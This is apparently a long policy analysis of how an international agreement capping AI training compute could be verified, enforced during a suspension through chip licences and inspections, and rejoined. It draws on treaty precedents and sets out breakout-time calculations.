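To enforce a rule of this kind, the agreement itself needs to set a consequence for missing meetings, since Russia simply stayed away from New START's commission. A party could still pause joint research for up to 90 days without penalty. But if a government closed the incident channel or missed two expert meetings in a row, chip deliveries to it could stop and inspectors could visit its data centres more often until it resumed participation.

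## Monitoring AI compute while an agreement is suspended

When Russia shut out American inspectors, the United States could still observe its missile silos by satellite. If a state suspended an AI agreement in the same way, the other parties would also have to rely on what they could observe without its help, and how much they could observe would vary considerably by method.

| Check | What happens when a party suspends | What it can show | What it misses |
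|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, cameras and sensors in data centres | Stops when the host refuses entry or unplugs the equipment | How many chips are there and, with good records, what they ran | Undeclared sites |
| Declarations and chip registers | Stop | What the state admits to owning | Anything it leaves out |
| Satellite images | Continue | Large data centres, and probably whether they are running | Small sites, and what the chips compute |
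| Electricity records | Stop, though power lines and substations stay visible | Large, steady loads | What uses the power |
| Chip sales records | Foreign sellers keep theirs | Legal purchases from abroad | Smuggled and home-made chips |
| Spies, intercepted messages and whistleblowers | Continue, at greater risk | Secret projects and intentions | Nobody can rely on finding everything |
| Location checks on chips | Stop if the state blocks the signal | Roughly where a chip is | What it computes |
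| Chip licences and shared keys | Work until the last licence expires, then stop the chips | Little, since they are controls | Chips without locks |

### Checks that stop with the inspections

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty with commentary from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the cap assumed in earlier examples, and puts runs above 10^22 under supervision. Within 120 days of the treaty's start, each party must move any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared sites. It must also hand over a register by then and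 update it every 90 days.

Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras would watch the declared sites, and instruments would measure power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare each job, and the treaty's technical body could rerun some jobs to check the declarations. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need constant physical access at first, because owners could probably bypass the security features of current chips.

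A government could stop all of this in a day by sending the inspectors home and unplugging the equipment. It might also be able to block inspections without suspending the agreement. The draft lets a party request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, up to 20 times a year in any one country, and the host must open the site within 24 hours. But the treaty's Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a model for the draft, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it.

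The draft's article on duration and withdrawal does not mention suspension, but another article would help, because it requires a state to switch off a site's chips if the technical body cannot tell what they are doing. Inspectors are supposed to confirm that the chips stay off, and they could not do so after a walkout. However, a large data centre gives off a lot of heat when running, so satellites could probably show whether the state had complied. Checking whether chips are on is much easier than finding out which program they are running. An AI agreement could therefore require a state to shut down any large site that it closes to inspectors for longer than the ten-day exemption.

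In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) classified the measures in eight proposals for AI agreements, including the draft treaty and a six-layer scheme by Mauricio Baker and colleagues. They found that the proposals focus more on watching declared sites than on finding hidden ones, which is a weakness if a party suspends the agreement. By their classification, Baker's scheme relies on inspectors, cameras, devices on and beside the chips, and reruns of computing jobs, all of which need the host's cooperation. It also includes satellites, signals intelligence and whistleblowers, which mostly do not.

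Once an agreement is suspended, the other parties will rely on the last inspection count for months, and that count can be wrong. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an American indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro for allegedly smuggling chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers. Inspectors should therefore switch machines on as well as read their labels.

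A state that objects mainly to foreign officers on its territory might accept checks that don't require visits. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that American regulators pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby embassy or trade office. The short deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from another country. For *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose team judged mail-in checks not secure enough. Even when a genuine chip arrives on time, regulators learn only that it was somewhere nearby.

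Another method would record all the data that enters and leaves a cluster at the data centre's link to the outside world. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), this would give inspectors raw evidence to compare with declared jobs, without either side having to trust the other's processors. The method would not reveal undeclared sites. The host could also disconnect the recorder, though the gap in the record would show when this happened.

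### What outsiders can still see

Large data centres are hard to hide because they must get rid of heat. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably find sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips. Such a site needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The estimate rests on a single image classifier, which found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller sites. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a state might still succeed in hiding 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

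Whether that is good enough depends on the cap. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would take about four months to reach 10^26 operations, but just over a day to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24. A lower cap therefore protects the parties only if they can also find smaller sites. If the cap falls every year to keep pace with better training methods, they will have to find ever smaller ones.

Several hidden sites could also share one training run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore propose tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than relying on spotting data centres. They doubt that power readings alone could distinguish training from other work if a state was trying to deceive, but think temporary access to its code would help. In satellite images, a data centre training a forbidden model looks much the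 same as one answering customers' questions.

Electricity records have a similar limit. A data centre, unlike an office, draws nearly the same power day and night, but so does a cryptocurrency mine, and the United States has at least 137 such mines. Utilities hold the records, so foreign governments would lose access when the host suspended the agreement, though they could still see substations and transmission lines. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of power, to check that nobody has converted one into a data centre. Inspectors would have to do this before a suspension.

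Sales records cover more of the world's chips. The research group Epoch AI matched 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace all but about a million of the rest. But Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, and foreign sellers have no records of chips that China makes itself.

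If the other parties stopped chip deliveries on the day of the suspension, they could combine the last register with estimates of smuggling and domestic production to work out roughly the most computing power the state could have. They could then estimate how large a run the state could carry out, but not tell whether it had done so.

Intelligence agencies and informants could sometimes help monitor AI compute during a suspension. The draft treaty leaves much of the verification to the American and Chinese intelligence agencies. It requires parties to offer asylum to whistleblowers, and forbids them to hide their activities from each other's satellites and sensors or to interfere with those systems. A state that suspended the whole treaty would claim to be free of the ban on concealment and interference when it mattered most. Drafters should list that ban among the duties that no party may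 suspend.

### Warheads and training runs

Nuclear negotiators also need checks that work without site visits, since the United States, Russia and China are unlikely to inspect one another's bases soon. Under "Cooperative Technical Means", a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, states would use their own or commercial satellites to count missile launchers on land and at sea and to track heavy bombers.

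That would suit a limit on launchers better than one on warheads, which are hidden inside the missiles. The United States has 400 deployed land-based missiles with one warhead each, and about half of them could carry three. The force could therefore hold between 400 and about 800 warheads, and its silos would look the same from space.

Still, a missile can carry only so many warheads, so counting launchers by satellite gives a useful upper limit on the number of warheads. Intelligence gathered from outside a country can also detect fairly small changes. The United States relied entirely on national technical means to find that Russia may have slightly exceeded its warhead limit in 2024.

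The corresponding ceiling for AI is much less useful. A state with 500,000 declared chips has enough computing power for a run far above the cap, and also has good reasons to own the chips. Because a warhead limit restricts what a state possesses, an inspector who returns to a missile base after three years can still count the warheads. A compute cap restricts how a state uses its chips, and a forbidden training run doesn't change them. The state can also copy the finished model and delete it from the data centre, so a later inspection might find no evidence of the run unless a sealed record survived.

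### How a licence or a shared key would change a walkout

Because outsiders cannot see a training run, several proposals build controls into the chips. Finke, citing work by Onni Aarne and James Petrie on flexible hardware guarantees, mentions a more favourable case than his proposal assumes. Members would jointly hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them could halt another's AI development by withholding its key.

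Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that sits beside each AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if somebody tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory for inspectors, control which other chips the AI chip may exchange data with, or enforce a licence.

1. The manufacturer builds in a lock, so that the chip runs only with a licence signed with a secret key.
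2. The key holder signs a licence for a fixed period or a fixed number of operations.
3. Before the licence runs out, the key holder checks that the state is complying and signs the next one.
4. If the state shuts out the inspectors, the key holder signs nothing.
5. The chips stop when their last licences expire.

Under a licence, a state that walks out loses computing power by default, without a vote to penalise it. Suppose again that a forbidden model is worth 15 to a state and the agreement is worth 10, so the state gains 5 by walking out. If walking out also stops imported chips whose services are worth 8, and the remaining chips give the state a 30% chance of finishing the model, it can expect to gain 4.5 from the model and lose 18 from the agreement and the chip services, so it stays.

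Scher and colleagues left such controls out of their main exit rules. Those rules require a departing state to remove or permanently disable its chip clusters during a twelve-month notice period, but the state could ignore them. Their commentary lists stronger options. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's data centres. All new chips could need approval from several parties to keep working. Or the parties could put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if a party walked out.

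Licences suit a suspension better than a permanent off-switch does. A government would hesitate to destroy a rival's data centres over a few missed inspections, and the rival would know that. An expired licence does no lasting damage, because the key holder can sign a new one when the inspectors return.

The parties would have to choose how long each licence lasts. A state would presumably walk out just after a renewal. With 500,000 chips, a weekly licence would give it time for a run three times the size of the cap, while a daily licence would limit the run to less than half the cap. But with daily licences, a fault in the licensing system could shut down a country's AI services within a day.

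It may be best to restrict the links between chips. Scher and Thiergart point out that a group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and slow connections to other chips can answer text queries but cannot take part efficiently in a large training run. Fast connections outside the group could therefore require daily licences and the chips themselves 90-day licences, so that if renewals stopped, the connections would be cut first and the chips would keep running. Better methods of training over slow connections would make this restriction less effective, which is one reason the draft treaty restricts research on those methods.

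### Objections to a shared off-switch

The most serious objection is that whoever can withhold a licence can use that power as pressure in any dispute. If only the United States could sign licences for China's imported chips, it could demand concessions on tariffs before signing the next one. The threat would be more credible than most, because refusing to sign would do the United States very little harm. Licensing would then tie the agreement to the other disputes its drafters had tried to keep separate from it.

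A partial remedy is to split the key, so that a chip needs signatures from any two of its own government, the rival government and the inspectorate. Its own government would always sign, so the chip would stop only if both the rival and the inspectorate refused. A quarrel over tariffs would then not stop the chips as long as the inspectors had access. A state could still corrupt the inspectorate or accuse it of bias. Governments are also unlikely to let their armed forces depend on chips that an enemy might help to switch off. The draft treaty allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, but every chip exempt from the licence would keep working after a walkout.

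Governments also fear hidden access, because a state that buys a chip with a foreign lock cannot be sure that the lock does nothing else. A thief who stole the keys could also shut down the chips. Nvidia campaigns under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The parties could publish the lock's design and test samples together, but it is hard to confirm that a finished chip matches its design. Scher and Thiergart also warn that existing chips may not withstand tampering by a determined government. A state that extracted a chip's secret key could fake the chip's location.

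Domestically made chips would escape the system. Tang and Tran (2026) concluded in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that American sales of the H200 chip did not appear to be slowing China's drive to build its own AI hardware. A foreign lock would give Chinese companies another reason to buy at home. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring factories to record every new chip from fabrication to installation, and halting production wherever that is impossible. Monitoring would be easier because only a few companies make the most advanced chipmaking equipment. But China would have to admit inspectors to its factories, and a suspension would end those visits. Chips that already had locks would then stop working, but the factories could make new ones without locks.

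The arrangement would also have to bind both sides. American companies design most of the world's AI chips, so locks only on exported chips would let the United States leave the agreement without penalty. To make the exchange fair, the United States would have to accept locks in its own data centres and give China one of the keys. That may be harder to get through Congress than the cap itself.

### How much of this exists today

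Location checks are the monitoring method closest to use. In the leading version, a trusted server sends a message to a chip, which signs a reply with its unique key, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 km of the server. Avellar and Grunewald report a basic prototype on H100 chips and say that Nvidia is developing its own version. They put the cost at under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The method does not work while chips are in transit. Smugglers could also disguise a chip's location by rerouting its traffic or taking over a server.

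Tavenner reports that the Georgetown team found only physical inspections and these signal checks to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than signal checks did. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a chip's location reveals little about its user. A chip in Singapore might serve an American company's customers or train models for a firm with ties to China.

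The United States may soon require some kind of check on exported chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill against chip smuggling, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. In July its backers expected it to go into the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for these chips, and that periodic audits would meet the requirement. Rehman objects that owners could prepare for audits held at regular intervals.

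The US semiconductor industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

The bill does not require locks. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, quotes a passage ruling out any reading that would require a kill switch. Location checks without locks would help only a little after a walkout. A suspending state could block the signals. If half a million chips stopped reporting at once, the other parties would know within hours that something had changed, but they would not know what the chips were doing and could not stop them.

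Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that on-chip controls secure enough for rival states were two to five years away. They thought weaker versions could be ready within months, and that engineers could retrofit existing chips in one to two years if governments already knew where the chips were. An agreement signed in 2027 would therefore have to start with inspectors at data centres and a duty to switch off any large site the inspectors could not enter. It could also require controls in every chip made after a fixed date. AI chips usually last only a few years, so chips with controls would gradually replace the old ones.

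## Setting the terms for coming back

Locked chips might persuade a government that has walked out to return, but the agreement still has to provide a way back. The ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START had no such provision, and governments have mostly settled the terms of a return at the time. Three recent returns went very differently. One was to the US-China agreement on science, and the other two, to agreements on grain shipments and climate change, are comparisons from outside technology and arms control.

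### Three cases of return

The United States and China signed their Science and Technology Agreement in January 1979 and renewed it about every five years. It sets the rules for research between government agencies, and about 30 agency protocols and 40 smaller agreements operate under it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024). By 2023 its American critics had many complaints. China had reportedly withheld flu strains needed for American vaccines, and in 2019 it cut off access to American-funded coronavirus work in Wuhan. The two governments extended the agreement by six months in August 2023 and again in February 2024 while they negotiated new terms. It lapsed on 27 August 2024.

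On 13 December the United States and China signed a five-year renewal and backdated it to 27 August, which formally removed the 108-day gap. According to VOA's *US, China sign 5-year amended agreement on science and technology cooperation*, the United States gained a dispute procedure, new safeguards for its researchers and a right to cancel projects over "bad faith action". It also narrowed the agreement to basic research in fields such as weather and geology. Beijing Review noted that this left out AI, semiconductors and quantum computing. China kept a five-year framework for co-operation that its foreign ministry had called "mutually beneficial".

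China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025) argues that the United States could have got more. The new text does not oblige either side to report patents from joint work, although American officials had found more than 400 Chinese patents tied to earlier projects. The Chinese version also mistranslates each country's "regulations" as a term for lower-level rules, which might let a ministry override the agreed terms on who owns an invention. The timing may not have helped, since the Biden administration had five weeks left when it renewed the agreement. Representative John Moolenaar, quoted in McKenzie's *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* (2024), called the renewal an attempt to "tie the hands of the incoming administration".

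The two governments had backdated a renewal before. The U.S. Department of State's *Scientific and Technological Cooperation* (2018) reproduces a January 2018 protocol in which they acknowledged that the agreement had terminated the previous October and extended it from the day after it ended. Backdating works well when nothing that happened during the gap needs undoing, but it would work badly for a compute cap. A training run that was lawful in October would become a breach when the parties signed in December, and the state that ran it would refuse to sign.

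Russia's absence from the Black Sea grain deal was much shorter. In July 2022 Russia and Ukraine each signed an agreement with Turkey and the United Nations that let ships carry grain out of three Ukrainian ports. On 29 October, after drones attacked its fleet at Sevastopol, Russia suspended its participation indefinitely. It claimed that the drones had used the shipping corridor and demanded guarantees. The other three parties kept the ships moving, and a dozen left Ukrainian ports on 31 October. Russia came back on 2 November, after talks with Turkey, and announced that Ukraine had promised in writing not to use the corridor for attacks. Ukraine's foreign ministry replied that Ukraine had promised nothing beyond the original deal.

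Russia got a guarantee that may have added nothing but that it could present at home as a success. It did not get the easier terms it had wanted since the summer for its own food and fertiliser exports. It kept pressing for them at each renewal and left for good in July 2023. By then the corridor had carried about 33 million tonnes, more than two-thirds of it after Russia's return.

By staying away, Russia had lost its role in inspecting the ships, while the grain moved anyway. The remaining members of an AI agreement could not carry on as easily, because they would be keeping to a cap that their rival had abandoned.

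In 2017 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, under which countries set their own targets for greenhouse gases, and offered to re-enter on terms fairer to Americans. France, Germany and Italy answered that nobody could renegotiate the agreement. The exit took effect on 4 November 2020. Joe Biden signed the papers to rejoin on his first day as president, and the United States became a member again 30 days later, after an absence of 107 days. It had won no changes to the text, and the other members imposed no conditions on its return.

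Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time a year later. In January 2026 he also announced that the country would leave the 1992 climate convention under which the agreement was adopted. Only members of the convention may join the agreement, so once that exit takes effect, a later president would have to rejoin both. An AI agreement built as a protocol to a broader treaty would have the same weakness.

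### How often states return

The fullest count of departures and returns is in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026). The researchers searched news archives for exits from 534 organisations and found 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. About half of the states that withdrew later rejoined. Their article in *Good to know*, on the political science website Good Authority, adds 101 cases in which members shut a state out, usually after a coup or a rigged election. Almost 80% of those states came back. Most of the organisations had told the excluded state what it must do to return, which may have helped, although a country can also recover from a coup for domestic reasons.

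There is less evidence on whether leaving works. The two authors find that a wish to negotiate change motivated two-thirds of withdrawals and that exit alone rarely brought deep change, but they don't count how often it brought smaller reforms. They report that governments fail to carry out about 90% of their threats to leave, though Khan (2025), in *Dr. Felicity Vabulas on her book “Exit from International Organizations”*, quotes Vabulas as putting the figure at 80%.

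Neither figure is a success rate, because some governments stayed after getting what they wanted and others stayed without getting much. In 2018 the United States gave a year's notice that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rates for international mail, and cancelled the notice after the members agreed to let it charge more for foreign parcels. Kenya got little from its threat to leave the International Criminal Court and is still a hostile member. Britain and Japan dropped their threats to leave the International Whaling Commission in 1959, once it had adjusted its policies, while the Netherlands left, returned in 1962, left again in 1970 and returned in 1977.

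Returns can also take a long time. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) lists 12 organisations that the United States left between 1919 and 2011. The United States rejoined six of them, and the median time from announcing the exit to returning was 14 years. A change of government or policy at home often mattered more than reform of the organisation. South Africa, for instance, rejoined the UN's food agency after apartheid ended, although the agency had not reformed to attract it.

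The same article found that organisations tended to last longer if the state that left came back. This may be a reason to let states return, but some of the pattern would appear even if returns had no effect, because states can return only to organisations that still exist.

These numbers are only a rough guide to an AI agreement. The data cover formal organisations with at least three members and a secretariat. They leave out treaties such as New START and executive agreements such as Paris, and a compute cap between two rivals would be more like New START than the postal union. An organisation also offers a returning state much the same seat it left, but the parties to a compute cap might be in quite different positions after even a few months.

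### What a return clause has to settle

The clause should give a state that meets the listed conditions the right to return on 30 days' notice without a vote, as the United States did when it rejoined the Paris Agreement. If the other parties could refuse, they could demand something in exchange for their consent, perhaps a concession on tariffs. A returning state should have to resume all its duties at once, so that it cannot receive chip deliveries while its data centres stay closed to inspectors. One official should certify the date of return, which would rule out a half-membership like the one North Korea claimed after pausing its withdrawal in 1993.

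Domestic law may be a bigger obstacle to rejoining than the other parties. Some lawyers think the Senate's original consent would let an American president rejoin a treaty without a new vote, but this is not settled. Legislatures could remove the doubt by approving a return in advance, for a fixed number of years, when they ratify the agreement.

The returning state would then have to make a fresh declaration of its chips, its data centres and the models it trained while it was outside. Inspectors could compare the list of chips with sales records and satellite images, but checking what the chips did is harder. At the rate assumed earlier, 500,000 chips can perform about 3.9 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, which is 39 times a cap of 10^26. Even if the state accounted for 97% of that computing, the remaining 3% would be enough for a training run above the cap.

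The nearest nuclear precedent for re-entry is South Africa, although it was joining the NPT for the first time. It secretly dismantled six finished bombs, joined in 1991 and admitted to the programme in 1993. It then opened its sites and production records, and inspectors found that the uranium still in store was consistent with what the plants could have made. This worked because enriched uranium is a physical stock that can be measured and checked against production records, and because the government wanted the inspectors to succeed. Computation leaves behind nothing that an inspector can weigh, so inspectors of AI would have to rely on records of what the chips computed.

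The agreement could give a state a reason to keep those records while it is outside. When the state returned, inspectors would assume that it had used all its unexplained computing for a single forbidden run, and its terms of return would depend on the size of that run. A state that had left a sealed recorder running could prove otherwise. The assumption would sometimes be unfair, for example if a fire destroyed the logs, so the state should be able to offer other evidence, such as letting inspectors repeat some of the jobs it says it ran.

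A period of closer inspection would follow. Its length should depend on how quickly inspectors would be likely to find a hidden model. If they had a one-in-five chance each month, they would find it within six months 74% of the time and within a year 93% of the time. The state could recover its benefits in steps as the inspections progressed. Its chips might get daily licences at first and longer ones later, and deliveries of new chips could resume once the inspectors had confirmed the declaration.

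All this also requires staff. A few months after the United States and China revived their science agreement, according to China IPR, the press reported that the State Department would close the office in charge of such agreements.

### What happens to a model trained outside

If a state returned to a nuclear treaty with too many warheads on its missiles, it could remove the extra ones while inspectors watched. A state can also delete a trained model in front of inspectors, but it has no way to prove that it kept no copy. Even a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up only two terabytes and fits on one portable drive. Article 72 of the Vienna Convention, which forbids acts that obstruct a treaty's resumption, does not solve this problem.

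Deleting every copy of the forbidden model would not restore the state's old position. Its engineers would remember which training methods had worked. The state could also have used the model to write a large body of text and solved problems, and could train a smaller model on that material after returning, without exceeding the cap. The terms of return therefore have to cover the data a forbidden model produced as well as its weights.

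Waiting might not help either. Suppose, as before, that better methods cut the operations needed for a given capability to a third each year. Under a fixed cap of 10^26 operations, other parties could lawfully match a model trained with 10^27 after about 2.1 years. But if the cap also fell to a third each year, to hold permitted capability steady, they could not catch up while the agreement lasted.

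The parties have four realistic options.

| Option | What it would involve | What the returning state keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the model | The state declares it and uses it as it likes | The whole advantage |
| Restrict its use | The state may run it for listed purposes at declared sites, but may not release it or train other models on its output | Permitted uses, and any secret ones |
| Put it under joint custody | The weights sit in a secure site, and the state and the inspectorate must both approve each use | Supervised use, and any hidden copy |
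| Reduce the state's later allowance | A lower cap on its new models for some years | The model itself |

*Accepting the model* requires the least work from inspectors, and it may be the only fair choice after a lapse. If the agreement expired, every party was free to train what it liked, so the sensible course is for all of them to declare what they trained and set a new cap. It is a bad rule after a walkout, because a state could leave, train the model it wanted, and return with it. The matching right suggested earlier would reduce that state's advantage, but only by loosening the cap for everyone.

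*Restricting use* works better against large-scale use than against secret use. A state could not easily hide a service with millions of customers. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. The two-terabyte model would fit in the memory of about 25 H100 chips, while satellites reliably detect data centres only from about 10,000 chips. Intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories, whose use would worry the other parties most, could manage with a single room of chips.

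*Joint custody* has the same gap, because the state could keep a hidden copy outside the vault. But inspectors could study the model for dangerous abilities and learn what its output looks like, which would give them a better chance of recognising a copy or a descendant. The state could keep using the model for medicine or research, which gives it a reason to admit it has the model. It would fear that the other parties might steal the weights, so the site would probably need to be on its territory, with the inspectorate holding one of two keys.

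*Reducing the allowance* is attractive because it does not depend on finding copies. But a state with a model from a training run ten times the size of the cap has little need for new models at the cap until its own is out of date, after about two years. A lower cap would barely affect it during that time. The penalty would have to start later, or restrict something the state needs immediately, such as new chips or its vote on the next revision.

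None of these measures would help if the state had published the weights while outside the agreement, because anyone could have downloaded them. The clause should treat open release as a separate offence with a heavier penalty. Otherwise a state might publish the model shortly before returning to avoid the restrictions.

Whichever terms the parties choose, the state must be better off declaring a model than hiding it. Suppose a hidden model is worth 10 to the state, but if inspectors find it, the state loses the model and suffers a penalty of 20. If the chance of discovery is *p*, hiding is worth 10 − 30*p* on average. If a declared model under joint custody is worth 6, the state should declare it whenever *p* is above 13%. If harsher terms cut the declared model's value to 1, the threshold rises to 30%. Inspectors who have just returned to a country after several months away may not have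 much more than a 13% chance of finding a hidden model, which is a reason to let the state keep some benefit from the models it declares.

### Returning too easily or not at all

A drafter can make return too easy or too hard. If return carries no penalty, a state can leave for a month, train a model and come back with it, and other states may then do the same. Research on Britain's exit from the EU, summarised by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, suggests that departures are more likely to spread when the remaining members accommodate the one that left, though nobody has tested this across many organisations. The United States rejoined the Paris Agreement without penalty and gave notice to leave again within four years, although the change of president explains the second departure better than the easy terms do.

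If returning is too hard, a pause becomes permanent. A government that has made its point, or a new one that has replaced it, will stay out if coming back means a humiliating inspection and the loss of its best model. The other parties then have to either keep to the cap without it or give up the cap.

For AI the second mistake is probably worse, at least once a state has left. The first forbidden model exists whether or not the state returns, but each further day outside gives 500,000 chips time for another 43% of a training run at the cap. The terms should therefore focus on stopping the next run. They should depend on how much the state could have computed unobserved, not on why it left, since motives are easy to dispute. A state that had paused joint research but kept its monitors on could resume with no conditions. One that had switched them off would face the declaration, the closer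 inspection and the rules on models, even after a short absence. In four days, the length of Russia's absence from the grain deal, 500,000 chips could complete a run 1.7 times the size of the cap.

The terms could become stricter with each month a state stays outside, up to a limit, to encourage an early return. Without a limit, a state that had been away for three years would have no reason to come back.

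A returning government also needs something to show its public, as Russia did in 2022. The agreement could promise it a hearing within 30 days on the complaint that made it leave, without committing to change anything. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas advise organisations to review grievances regularly with all members instead of answering each unhappy member separately. If the cap is revised annually, the hearing could feed into the next review, so that a government would not get its complaint heard much sooner by leaving than by staying.

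An agreement could penalise a second departure more heavily than a return. For five years after it returned, a state might have to accept shorter licences on its chips and receive new chips in smaller instalments. Those terms would do little to deter a government from returning, and would leave it with less computing power if it left again.

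## Testing a draft agreement with numbers

This section applies the suggested clauses to a short draft agreement with specific numbers, to show how they work together. The draft has two parties, State A and State B, which lead the world in AI and each own 500,000 advanced chips. Its terms are deliberately minimal.

1. Neither state lets anyone in its territory use more than 10^26 operations to train one model.
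2. Each state declares its large data centres and admits inspectors to them.
3. The agreement runs for five years, and the two states can extend it by two years if both agree.
4. Either state may withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests.

The term, the extension and the notice period follow Finke's proposal. The draft has no rules on suspension, penalties or return. The payoffs below are illustrative, so they can show which way a clause pushes a government but can't predict what a real government would do.

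### How long a breakout would take

A state breaks out of this agreement by training a model above the cap, and how long that takes depends on its stock of chips, usually measured against Nvidia's H100. Nvidia's product page lists the H100's speed as 1,979 teraFLOPS (trillion operations a second) for 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. But according to Spheron, a company that rents out H100s, that figure assumes the chip skips half the numbers because they are zeros. Ordinary training can't rely on this shortcut, and without it the speed is 989 teraFLOPS, or about 10^15 operations a second.

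Even that is a peak, because chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Estimates of the share of this peak that developers achieve vary. Scher and colleagues assumed 50% in their cost figures. In a reply to a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), Vladimir Nesov wrote that he had been using 60–70% for Anthropic's models and now guesses about 40%.

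At 40% of their peak speed, 100,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second, so they reach 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. They would need 39 days at 30% and 17 at 70%. A million H100s would take about three days at 40%.

| Chips, at 40% of peak speed | Time to reach the cap of 10^26 | Time for a run ten times the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 29 days | 289 days |
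| 500,000 H100s | 6 days | 58 days |
| 1 million H100s | 3 days | 29 days |
| 500,000 B200s | 2 days | 23 days |

The B200 is a later Nvidia chip with a peak of up to about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that peak it sustains 10^15, the rate assumed in earlier examples, so those examples apply to a state with B200s. A state with H100s would need two and a half times as long.

The time needed to reach the cap also depends on the number format used in training. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so 100,000 of them could reach the cap in about 14 days if the developer trained in 8 bits. According to Nesov, Nvidia's newer Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast in 8 bits as in 16. An inspector who knows only that certain chips ran for a month therefore can't tell how many operations they performed. The agreement should either require operators to record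 the format or have inspectors assume the fastest one unless the operator proves otherwise. American export rules account for format by rating chips on total processing performance (speed times number length), which gives an H100 the same score in both formats but would not do so for Rubin.

These times are short compared with the notice period. If State A gave notice and immediately ignored the cap, it could use its 500,000 H100s to finish two training runs, each ten times the permitted size, before its withdrawal took effect.

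A cap on each run also leaves a lot of computing unrestricted. A million H100s could complete about 126 runs at the cap in a year. Nesov thinks both OpenAI and Anthropic continue training an existing model instead of starting again. A developer could use this method to build a large model in stages, each below the cap. The draft therefore has to define what counts as one model, and its first article should count all the operations that went into a model and its predecessors.

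### What the number of operations fails to measure

A cap on operations is useful only if operations roughly track what a model can do. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, published evidence that they track it less well than many people had assumed. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), the main disclosure was that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to backslashN, the company's figure includes the later stages of training.

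So the draft's cap would have permitted most of a leading company's models in the year before the agreement began. backslashN called this bad news for agreements that depend on checking compute, because small, unmonitored groups of chips may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Nesov was less worried, pointing out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more compute. He guessed that one of its strongest, Claude Fable 5.0, needed about 3 × 10^26 operations, and that newer methods have since cut the compute needed to about a third. If both guesses are right, the cap would have blocked that model when Anthropic trained it, but would allow an equally capable one a few months later.

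Other companies' models show the same problem. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the older GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later training of a smaller model.

A cap that falls each year could offset this, but nobody knows the right rate. If the cap fell to a third of its previous level each year, the rate assumed earlier, it would be about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP in the fifth year. That is close to the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training outright, and they note that some near-frontier models of 2025 used only four or five times their limit. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites reliably find, would need 289 days to reach the cap in the first year and less than four days in the fifth.

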